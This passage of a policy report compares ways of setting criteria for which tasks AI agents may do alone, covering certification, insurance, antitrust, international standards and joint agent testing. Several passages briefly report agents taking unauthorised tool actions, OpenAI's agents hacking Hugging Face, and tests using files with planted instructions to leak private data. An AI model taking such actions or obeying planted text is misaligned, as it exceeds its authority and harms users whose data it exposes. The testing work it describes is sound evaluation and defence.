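OpenAI gave up a product launch, which makes its concern credible, but its decision is of limited use as a criterion for other developers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The news reports do not give a score that would have met it, so another developer could see the same behaviour in its own model and release it in good faith.

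Outside assessors may make such decisions easier to compare. In November OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. If the same assessors worked inside several companies and published results in the same format, customers could compare the models on how well they stay within their authority.

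### Why the criteria differ

One reason is that each company loses a different amount from a mistake. In the decision rule given earlier, L is the loss from an uncaught error. If a wrong dose leads to $500,000 in damages and the developer's terms make the start-up responsible for them, the developer's L is close to its legal costs and the harm to its reputation, while the start-up's L is the full $500,000. The patient's loss may be larger than either. All three could therefore agree on the error rate and still disagree about whether a doctor needs to check the app's doses.

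Companies also differ in whom they want to protect. Anthropic's policy waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but requires a qualified reviewer when a claim is refused or only partly paid. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the claimant. For large claims, an insurer worried about fraud might instead have staff check payments more closely than refusals. Both companies could call their rules "risk-based", though the rules address different risks.

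A developer's rules also depend on which customers it serves. In 2025 Anthropic specified that its high-risk requirements applied only to output that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses (*Usage policy update*). The 2026 policy drops that distinction, applies to anyone who makes a high-risk recommendation about an individual, and adds rules for AI that controls equipment. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* notes that Claude had taken on longer and more independent work in the year since the previous version. The same revision removed journalism from the high-risk list, according to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). If one company's list changes this much in a year, several companies are unlikely to arrive at the same list independently.

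A company that buys an AI product often can't tell which model it runs on. A clinic that buys the advice app, for example, might not know which usage policy applies. Anthropic's disclosure rule requires the start-up to reveal that it used AI, but not to name Anthropic, Claude or the model. The start-up might also switch developers to save money. A clinic can partly address these problems by requiring the supplier, in its contract, to name the model, give notice before changing it, and share test results for the tasks the clinic cares about, though small buyers rarely have the bargaining power to get all three.

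### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. An organisation can follow the standard without being certified, or it can hire a certification body to audit it. Certification lets buyers rely on that audit instead of inspecting the organisation themselves.

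The auditor first reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the documented procedures. The organisation must show that it has assessed the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assigned responsibilities, and set up internal audits and a way to correct failures. The standard's annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

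None of this determines which tasks an AI system may do. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor checks that it applies them. One insurer could let an AI agent refuse claims below $1,000 while another left every refusal to staff, and both could pass the audit. Anthropic and Google have both obtained certificates for AI products, yet their policies on medical advice differ, as the table above shows.

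The auditor also doesn't usually measure how often a system is wrong. A company could have a well-documented management system and still use a refund agent that overpays one customer in 20, if it had recorded the problem and was dealing with it. A certificate applies to a stated scope, so a buyer should check that it covers the product on offer and not only, say, the supplier's cloud platform.

There appears to be no published comparison showing that certified organisations have fewer AI incidents. A simple comparison would be hard to interpret. If certified companies reported fewer incidents, the reason may be that careful companies, which would have had fewer incidents anyway, are the ones that seek certification. Certification could also increase the number of reported incidents, since a company with a good procedure for recording failures finds more of them. A convincing study would follow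 the same companies before and after certification and compare them with similar uncertified companies over the same years.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to testing the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, launched it in 2025. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

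An auditor checks that the company has the required controls, such as limits on which tools the agent can call and a plan for responding to failures. Testers also try to make the agent leak data, invent facts, follow planted instructions or take unauthorised actions. A certificate lasts a year, and the tests must be repeated at least quarterly. Testing for unauthorised tool calls is directly relevant to the fault OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, which an audit of paperwork would probably miss.

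Quarterly testing still leaves long gaps if a supplier can replace the model overnight. Under the 3/n rule, a run of failed attacks is also only limited evidence of security, and a real attacker will look for kinds of attack that the testers did not try. A buyer should therefore ask for the test report, including which tasks and tools it covers, as well as the certificate.

AIUC also arranges insurance for agents that meet its standard. This can be a strength, because insurers lose money if they cover an agent that the tests wrongly passed. But AIUC, which writes the standard, also gains business when more agents qualify. Which incentive is stronger depends on how each loss is split between AIUC and the insurers behind it. There is no public evidence yet that certified agents cause fewer incidents than comparable uncertified agents, probably because the standard is too new.

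### Insurers' conditions

An insurer can set criteria for delegation without publishing a standard. Before covering a company's AI agent, it can ask what the agent does, how much the agent can spend, who approves large payments and how the company tested it. The insurer can then refuse cover, exclude some tasks, cap payouts or change the price.

Suppose an insurer expects an AI payment agent to cause $200,000 in losses a year, or $80,000 if a person approves every payment over $10,000. The insurer can charge up to $120,000 less a year if the company requires these approvals. If they cost the company $50,000 a year in staff time, any discount above that gives it a financial reason to keep a person involved, whatever its managers think of AI.

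Insurers have begun both to exclude AI risks and to cover them. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. A company whose insurer adopts them may have no cover if its chatbot defames somebody. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla arranged a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model before offering cover, so its check is closer to measuring an error rate than to reviewing a set of procedures.

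Insurers need a record of past losses to set these prices, and for AI agents that record is short. Companies that depend on the same model might also all suffer losses on the same day, just as the three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure. An insurer that can't estimate such a loss may exclude it, which leaves the worst outcomes uninsured. Prices also don't reflect harms that never lead to a claim, because those harms don't add to the insurer's costs. Many people harmed by an AI system never make a claim, such as a job applicant who doesn't know why software ranked them 300th.

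Insurance claims records could eventually provide the best evidence on which safeguards work, because insurers see many companies and have money at stake. Insurers don't appear to have published data showing whether companies that meet their AI conditions have fewer incidents, so for now a lower premium reflects only what the insurer expects.

### The competition-law problem

Developers could reach common criteria faster by agreeing on them directly, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on. US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. OpenAI made an ordinary business decision when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on its own. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed not to release any model that failed a particular test, customers could argue that they had conspired to withhold products.

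Sam Altman and Dario Amodei joined other industry leaders in September in calling for slower AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On September 18, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers describe the leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement among competitors. The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, since executives can reach the same opinion and announce it in the same month without making one.

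A good motive might not protect the companies if there was an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, rejecting its defence that cheap engineering endangered the public. The court held that Congress, not the competitors, should decide whether competition is good for safety.

Setting technical standards is safer, because courts recognise that standards often help customers, and they weigh those benefits against the harm. But in the 1980s, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring recruited people to attend a standards meeting and vote against plastic conduit, a rival product, and the Supreme Court held in 1988 that they could be liable. A standard for AI agents that only the largest developers could afford to meet might provoke a similar complaint from smaller ones, particularly if the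 largest developers had written it.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety together. Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about work that companies can do separately, such as publishing their test methods, reporting incidents and adopting an open standard, because none of it requires a promise to a rival. Amodei is right about a joint commitment to delay a model, which is worth little unless the companies bind one another, and doing so creates the legal risk.

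OpenAI has since proposed something closer to a joint commitment. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the plan, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before they pushed AI past each of a series of agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and says its own pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at this disadvantage. The plan does not specify the threshold or how to pass the check. It deals with how capable a model may become, so it would not settle whether an app needs a doctor to check a dose.

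Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). There is a good case for this, because an exemption for "safety" talks could protect agreements on prices or on which customers to refuse, and it would be hard to withdraw once companies relied on it. Guidance could specify what cooperation is acceptable, for instance by allowing companies to share results of tests for unauthorised actions but not their product release dates.

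Guidance is weak because it mainly describes what the regulators themselves will do. It doesn't bind the courts or stop private parties from suing. Subscribers brought the September case, and private plaintiffs who win under US antitrust law can recover three times their losses. A company's lawyers might still advise against a joint release test that the regulators had approved. Only Congress could remove that risk completely. A narrow statute could protect the exchange of safety information while leaving agreements on prices and release dates open to challenge.

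## Making criteria comparable across countries

Governments can agree on common criteria without the antitrust risk that rival AI companies face. They can write a standard together, map their separate frameworks onto one another, accept each other's certificates, or run the same tests. These methods have made things like vocabulary and paperwork comparable. But a company that sells one AI agent in ten countries still can't get a single answer about which tasks the agent may do alone.

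### International standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, whose experts draft the text. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. An ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop.

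ISO/IEC 42001, to which Anthropic and Google have certified products, covers how an organisation manages AI but not which tasks it may delegate. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 terminology standard, comes closer. It ranks systems from no automation, through assistance and several degrees of automation, to autonomy, where a system can change its own goals without outside control. Two countries could use this scale to agree that a refund agent is highly automated, but they would still not know whether a wrong refund matters, because the scale doesn't cover the consequences of errors.

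This gap results partly from how the committee works. China, France and the United States can all vote for a requirement to assess an AI system's risks, because each can still decide which risks are acceptable. A list of tasks that AI must not do alone would get far fewer votes.

### European harmonised standards

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the EU's AI Act in a joint committee called JTC 21. These standards can have a legal effect that ISO standards don't. Once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

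For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate. Without a standard, the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants has to choose its own measure of accuracy and defend it to a regulator. If a standard specified a method, the provider could follow it, and the regulator would have to show why that wasn't enough. The standard would not change the tool's risk class, which the Act sets.

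The JTC 21 committee began a separate European standard for providers' quality management because it could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the EU AI Act requires providers to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights whatever their objectives are.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but legislators did not finish the Act until 2024, so the drafters began while its text could still change. They also had little to copy. For example, there was no accepted limit on how many qualified applicants a ranking tool may wrongly reject, as there has long been on how hot a toaster's handle may get.

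According to Cooley, the duties for listed uses such as hiring were postponed by 16 months mainly because the standards were late. Companies would otherwise have had to show that they complied without finished benchmarks. The law didn't strictly depend on the standards, since a provider may comply by other means and the Commission can write its own specifications if the standards are late. But each provider would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and authorities in 27 countries might have judged those guesses differently.

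### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a document that maps the requirements of one standard or framework onto those of another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, including some with ISO standards and one in 2023 with AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. A company that has already documented its work for one framework can check the crosswalk to see what it can reuse for the other.

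A crosswalk can match two requirements that aren't equivalent. One item in NIST's framework calls for an organisation to define, assess and document its processes for human oversight. A crosswalk could sensibly match this to Article 14 of the AI Act, which also concerns oversight. If a company's documented process is for one clerk to approve 400 actions an hour, it has arguably done what NIST recommends. But Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively, which nobody can do with nine seconds per action.

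Each pair of rule sets also needs its own crosswalk, so the eight sets compared earlier would require 28, and a change to any one set could make seven of them out of date. Mapping each set onto a single common framework would take only eight crosswalks, but someone would have to choose the framework.

### Mutual recognition

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country accepts test results or certificates from another, even if their rules differ. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998. It lets an approved American laboratory test telecommunications equipment against EU rules, so the manufacturer doesn't need a second laboratory in Europe. The manufacturer still has to meet both sets of rules. Some parts took much longer to work; the two sides didn't rely fully on each other's inspections of factories that make human medicines until 2019.

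The AI Act allows for similar agreements, under which bodies outside the EU could assess high-risk systems. These agreements would help little with hiring tools, because providers normally assess those tools themselves, so there is no independent certificate to recognise. The United States also has no federal certificate for private employers' ranking tools to offer in exchange.

Singapore and Finland have shown that mutual recognition can work for a narrower question, the cybersecurity of smart home devices. Since 2021 they have accepted each other's labels, and a Finnish label counts as the third of Singapore's four levels. They could do this because both labels draw on the same European technical standard. Governments that wanted to recognise each other's certificates for AI agents would first need a test they all trusted.

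### NIST's initiative for AI agents

On February 17, 2026, NIST's AI centre launched an initiative that might eventually produce such tests. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three parts: supporting industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols for agents, and researching agent security and identity.

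NIST first requested information on agent security, due March 9, and comments on a concept paper about agent identity, due April 2. It also planned meetings from April on what prevents particular industries from adopting AI. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early, before the resulting standards influence what public bodies buy and how regulators supervise firms.

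Identity is important for delegation between organisations. If a Japanese company's AI purchasing agent orders parts from a German supplier, the supplier needs to know whose agent it is and how much it may spend. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on this subject.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, recommends ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent exceeds its authority, including checking and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, intended to give later standards a common language. It is taking comments until December 18.

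These documents could help a deployer secure an agent, but they don't sort tasks into tiers. The two most recent use the term "super intelligence" where the February announcement used "AI". An official in Singapore or Brussels comparing definitions first has to work out whether an "SI agent" is something new. Judging by the definition in *Key Practices*, it is much the same as an AI agent.

### One test in nine languages

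Governments have also tried running the same tests. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

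The network's third joint exercise was its first on agents, and all the members except the United States took part. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) gives the publication date as July 17, 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results.

One half of the exercise tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The testers prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were ordinary requests involving a file with a planted instruction to send private data to a stranger. The rest were ordinary but easy to get wrong, such as sending information to a contact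 who shares a name with someone else. The agents used simulated tools, so no real data leaked. People marked each agent's actions, reasoning and final answer as a pass or a fail, and two other AI models marked them separately.

| Tasks passed | Model A (larger, closed) | Model B (smaller, open) |
|---|---|---|
| Average across languages | 46% | 23% |
| Worst language | 33% | 14% |
| Best language | 57% | 35% |

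Agents passed slightly more tasks in English overall, but not for both models or for every kind of task. Each result comes from a single run of 156 tasks, so a pass rate near 46 per cent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The models are also old now, and the testers deliberately gave them few safeguards.

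The exercise is more useful for showing how repeating a test can go wrong. If a translator changed a customer's name in the task but not in the tool that looks the customer up, the agent would fail for a reason unrelated to safety. The marking scheme also mixed safety with ability. In some ordinary tasks, an agent that couldn't operate the tools got the same failing mark as one that leaked a password.

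The markers also disagreed about what counts as harm. They debated whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Using AI models as judges did not settle such questions. The better judge's verdicts differed from the human markers' on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41 per cent. Both were usually more lenient than the human markers, but stricter in Mandarin. If each country relied on an AI judge in its own language, the results might not be comparable even with perfect translations.

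Singapore ran the main tests in this half, while the other countries translated tasks and marked results. The other half, on cybersecurity, came closer to repeating a test in different places. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on hacking exercises from the same starting configuration, then each varied some settings. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than changing the instructions or tools. So a country that reported only that "the agent solved half its hacking tasks", without naming the benchmark, would have told the others very little.

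Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success but not the other's. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E, but *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), names Model F. A regulator that relied on the summary could adjust the wrong model. Faults in the test computers were a larger problem, as the models encountered them in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed.

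The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has continued its work through smaller projects. South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak data during realistic multi-step jobs, as reported in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). In July 2026 the network published its first shared guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and record the results. The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, though the network says many of the same practices apply to them. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so governments can follow the same procedure and still disagree about whether a score is good enough.

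### Why the answers still differ

The EU classifies AI systems, while Britain classifies individual decisions. A table that matches EU categories to British ones can't convert one classification into the other. For a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, the British classification depends on facts about the recruiter that the tool's provider doesn't have.

The criteria also protect different interests. Canada's directive for federal departments includes effects on the sustainability of ecosystems when setting a system's impact level. The US memorandum on high-impact AI lists strategic assets, including classified information, but not ecosystems. An agent that recommends fishing quotas could therefore score highly in Canada because of its effects on ecosystems, which the US definition doesn't list.

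Language and local law can change both the agent's behaviour and the right answer. In the joint exercise, one of the models replied in Telugu to only about half of the Telugu tasks, so anyone approving it based on English tests would have missed the problem. Sending a patient's record to a doctor may be routine in one country and require specific consent in another, and translating the task does not settle which rule applies.

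Rivalry gives governments a reason to prefer their own standards. NIST's announcement describes "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim of the agent initiative. NIST (2026) also says its AI centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the testing network. Other members presumably promote their own interests too, if less openly. China, which makes the best open models, does not belong to the network.

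Finally, AI changes faster than standards committees work. ISO/IEC 42001 was published before companies widely used agents, and the network's 2026 guidance still deferred agents to later work. A typical ISO standard takes three years to develop. If the length of tasks AI can finish kept doubling at the rate in the METR update described earlier, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time.

### Where the delegable work is

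Even identical criteria would affect some economies much more than others. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) estimates how much work AI agents could take over in 146 countries. Two of Anthropic's Claude models rated 18,796 task descriptions from a US occupational database on a four-level scale, from no meaningful role for an agent to full delegation, where a person only assigns the task and accepts the result. The paper then weights the ratings by how many people in each country do each kind of job.

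| Countries by income | Workers (millions) | Work at least partly delegable | Equivalent number of workers (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 634 | 48.7% | 309 |
| Upper-middle | 615 | 35.0% | 215 |
| Lower-middle | 916 | 28.3% | 259 |
| Low | 170 | 22.5% | 38 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. Only 2.5 per cent of the world's work could be delegated in full.

The gap in scores between rich and poor countries comes from their different mixes of jobs. Every task gets the same rating everywhere, so an accountant's work counts as equally delegable in Kenya and Canada. Poorer countries have more farmers, builders and labourers, whose mostly physical work is harder to delegate because agents have no bodies. In an invented example, 70 per cent of office work and 15 per cent of manual work is delegable. A country where 60 per cent of work is in offices and the rest is manual would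 score 48 per cent. With only 14 per cent of work in offices, it would score 23 per cent.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño rated what agents can technically do, not what the law allows. The models flagged tasks that require a person because of a law, licence or liability, but gave each task a single answer for all countries. The index therefore treats a country that lets anyone prepare a client's tax return the same as one that requires a licence. It can show where delegation rules will matter most, but not where they are strictest.

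The study also shows how hard it is to rate tasks consistently, even on a shared scale. Two models followed the same written instructions, but one placed 35.3 per cent of the world's work in the delegable levels and the other placed 51.4 per cent there. They disagreed on about a third of tasks, and the headline figures use the lower rating in those cases. When people rated 300 of the tasks, they chose the same level as the models' combined rating 71 per cent of the time. Two regulators applying the same rules could easily differ as much.

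According to the table's figures, about 62 per cent of the world's delegable work is outside high-income countries, but Kenya is the only member of the testing network that isn't a rich country or bloc. Common criteria written by the current members might therefore suit a London insurer better than a call centre in Manila.

### Driving levels and vehicle rules

Regulators have faced this problem before, with automated cars. In 2014 SAE International, an engineers' association, published a scale that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could). At Level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a mapped city in good weather. ISO later published the scale jointly with SAE.

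The driving automation levels gave regulators a common vocabulary, but they don't measure safety. A manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the car to do, so a car that drives badly can still be Level 4.

A UN forum in Geneva writes binding technical rules for vehicles. Under a 1958 agreement, if one country approves a system under a UN regulation, the other countries that apply that regulation must accept the approval. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 automated lane-keeping systems. At first it allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The forum later raised the limit to 130. The United States doesn't belong to the 1958 agreement and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles against US rules.

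Traffic law, liability and permission to operate stayed national. A German approval can let a manufacturer sell its system in another country, but it doesn't entitle a driver there to read email at the wheel. In the United States, such decisions can vary by state. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 without any change in their SAE level.

### Risk categories for medical software

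In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published a shared way to describe the risk of software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. It sorts this software into four categories, and software in Category IV has the greatest impact on patients.

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software guides care | Software only informs |
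|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Each jurisdiction kept its own legal classes. Software that detects a probable stroke on a brain scan and alerts a specialist falls in Category III, because the situation is critical and the software guides care. EU guidance places it in Class IIb, the third of four classes, while US regulators put this kind of software in Class II, the middle of three. A manufacturer can reuse its description of the patients and of what the software does, but it needs a separate authorisation in each market.

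The differences are larger for software that only gives advice. The EU generally puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least Class IIa, which requires an outside assessment. In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some advisory software from the definition of a medical device if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Despite the shared categories, the EU and US still disagree about how much to trust a human reviewer, and their rules on hiring tools differ on the same point.

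Both precedents are easier cases than AI agents. A lane-keeping system performs one task, and a stroke detector has a stated medical use, so regulators in different countries at least know they are discussing the same task. General-purpose agents have no fixed task, so a shared vocabulary for them would have to describe the task and the agent's permissions as well as the product.

### Uniform criteria or local ones

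Uniform criteria would save money. Suppose a company sells an agent in ten countries and each requires its own $200,000 test, for a total of $2 million. If all ten accepted one test and each added a $20,000 check of local law and language, the company would pay $400,000. The saving matters most to small companies, which might otherwise sell in only one or two markets.

Uniformity would also reduce forum shopping, where a company chooses the country with the loosest rules. The AI Act already limits this for Europe because, as Cooley notes, it also covers systems whose output is used in the EU. An employer in Paris can't escape it by having a firm outside the EU rank its applicants. But if every country extended its rules abroad like this without aligning them, a company would have to satisfy many conflicting sets of rules.

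Countries risk agreeing on a poor standard too early. In the joint exercise, the first marking instructions for the AI judges listed only ways to fail. The judges marked some successful outcomes as failures, so the testers rewrote the instructions to define passes as well. They could do that within one project, but if the first version had already been an international standard cited in laws and contracts, correcting it might have taken years.

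A single set of criteria also takes choices away from voters. The EU's legislators banned emotion recognition at work, and a worldwide standard would either drop that ban or impose it on countries whose legislators never voted for it. Standards committees are a poor substitute for a legislature, since a large company can afford to send experts to years of meetings and a patients' group often can't. Until recently, people often had to pay to read European standards. In March 2024, in a case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

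Local variation also produces evidence if places measure their results the same way. Other governments would learn more from Utah's prescribing pilots if every pilot used the same method to count missed allergies.

The best arrangement for most tasks is for countries to share test evidence and set their own limits on how often a system may fail. Suppose an agent completes 300 agreed test cases without sending data to the wrong person, which is evidence that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. One country might accept that rate for a library's booking service. Another might require 0.1 per cent for the same service, and could ask for 2,700 more cases instead of running its own test from scratch.

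This arrangement doesn't work when the harm crosses borders. If an agent under test in one country breaks into computers in another, the people who bear the loss had no say in how much risk was acceptable. The argument for a common minimum standard is much stronger in those cases. Similarly, countries don't each choose their own rules for aircraft that fly over their neighbours.

### The position in late 2026

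The EU is trying again for a global agreement, partly because of incidents like these. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU hopes President Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make a deal more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, who leads EU technology policy, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She warned that incidents such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to recur.

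Uuk also describes an open letter whose signatories urge the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. They want Europe to be able to check companies' claims about their own models, because the strictest duties currently depend on what the companies declare.

The US government has shown little interest in binding rules. On November 19, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they can't negotiate a treaty, and ordinary laws need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

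Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found the United States and China moving apart, but by late September they had begun a dialogue on AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #82*. At the UN, new co-chairs are preparing a second Global Dialogue on AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they use the UN scientific panel's work to structure it.

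A binding agreement on which tasks AI may do therefore looks unlikely soon. Shared testing has better prospects because it needs no treaty, and the United States was still a member of the testing network when it met in Seoul in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. That guidance could give governments a common way to measure how often an agent sends someone's data to the wrong person, even if they never agree on what rate is acceptable.
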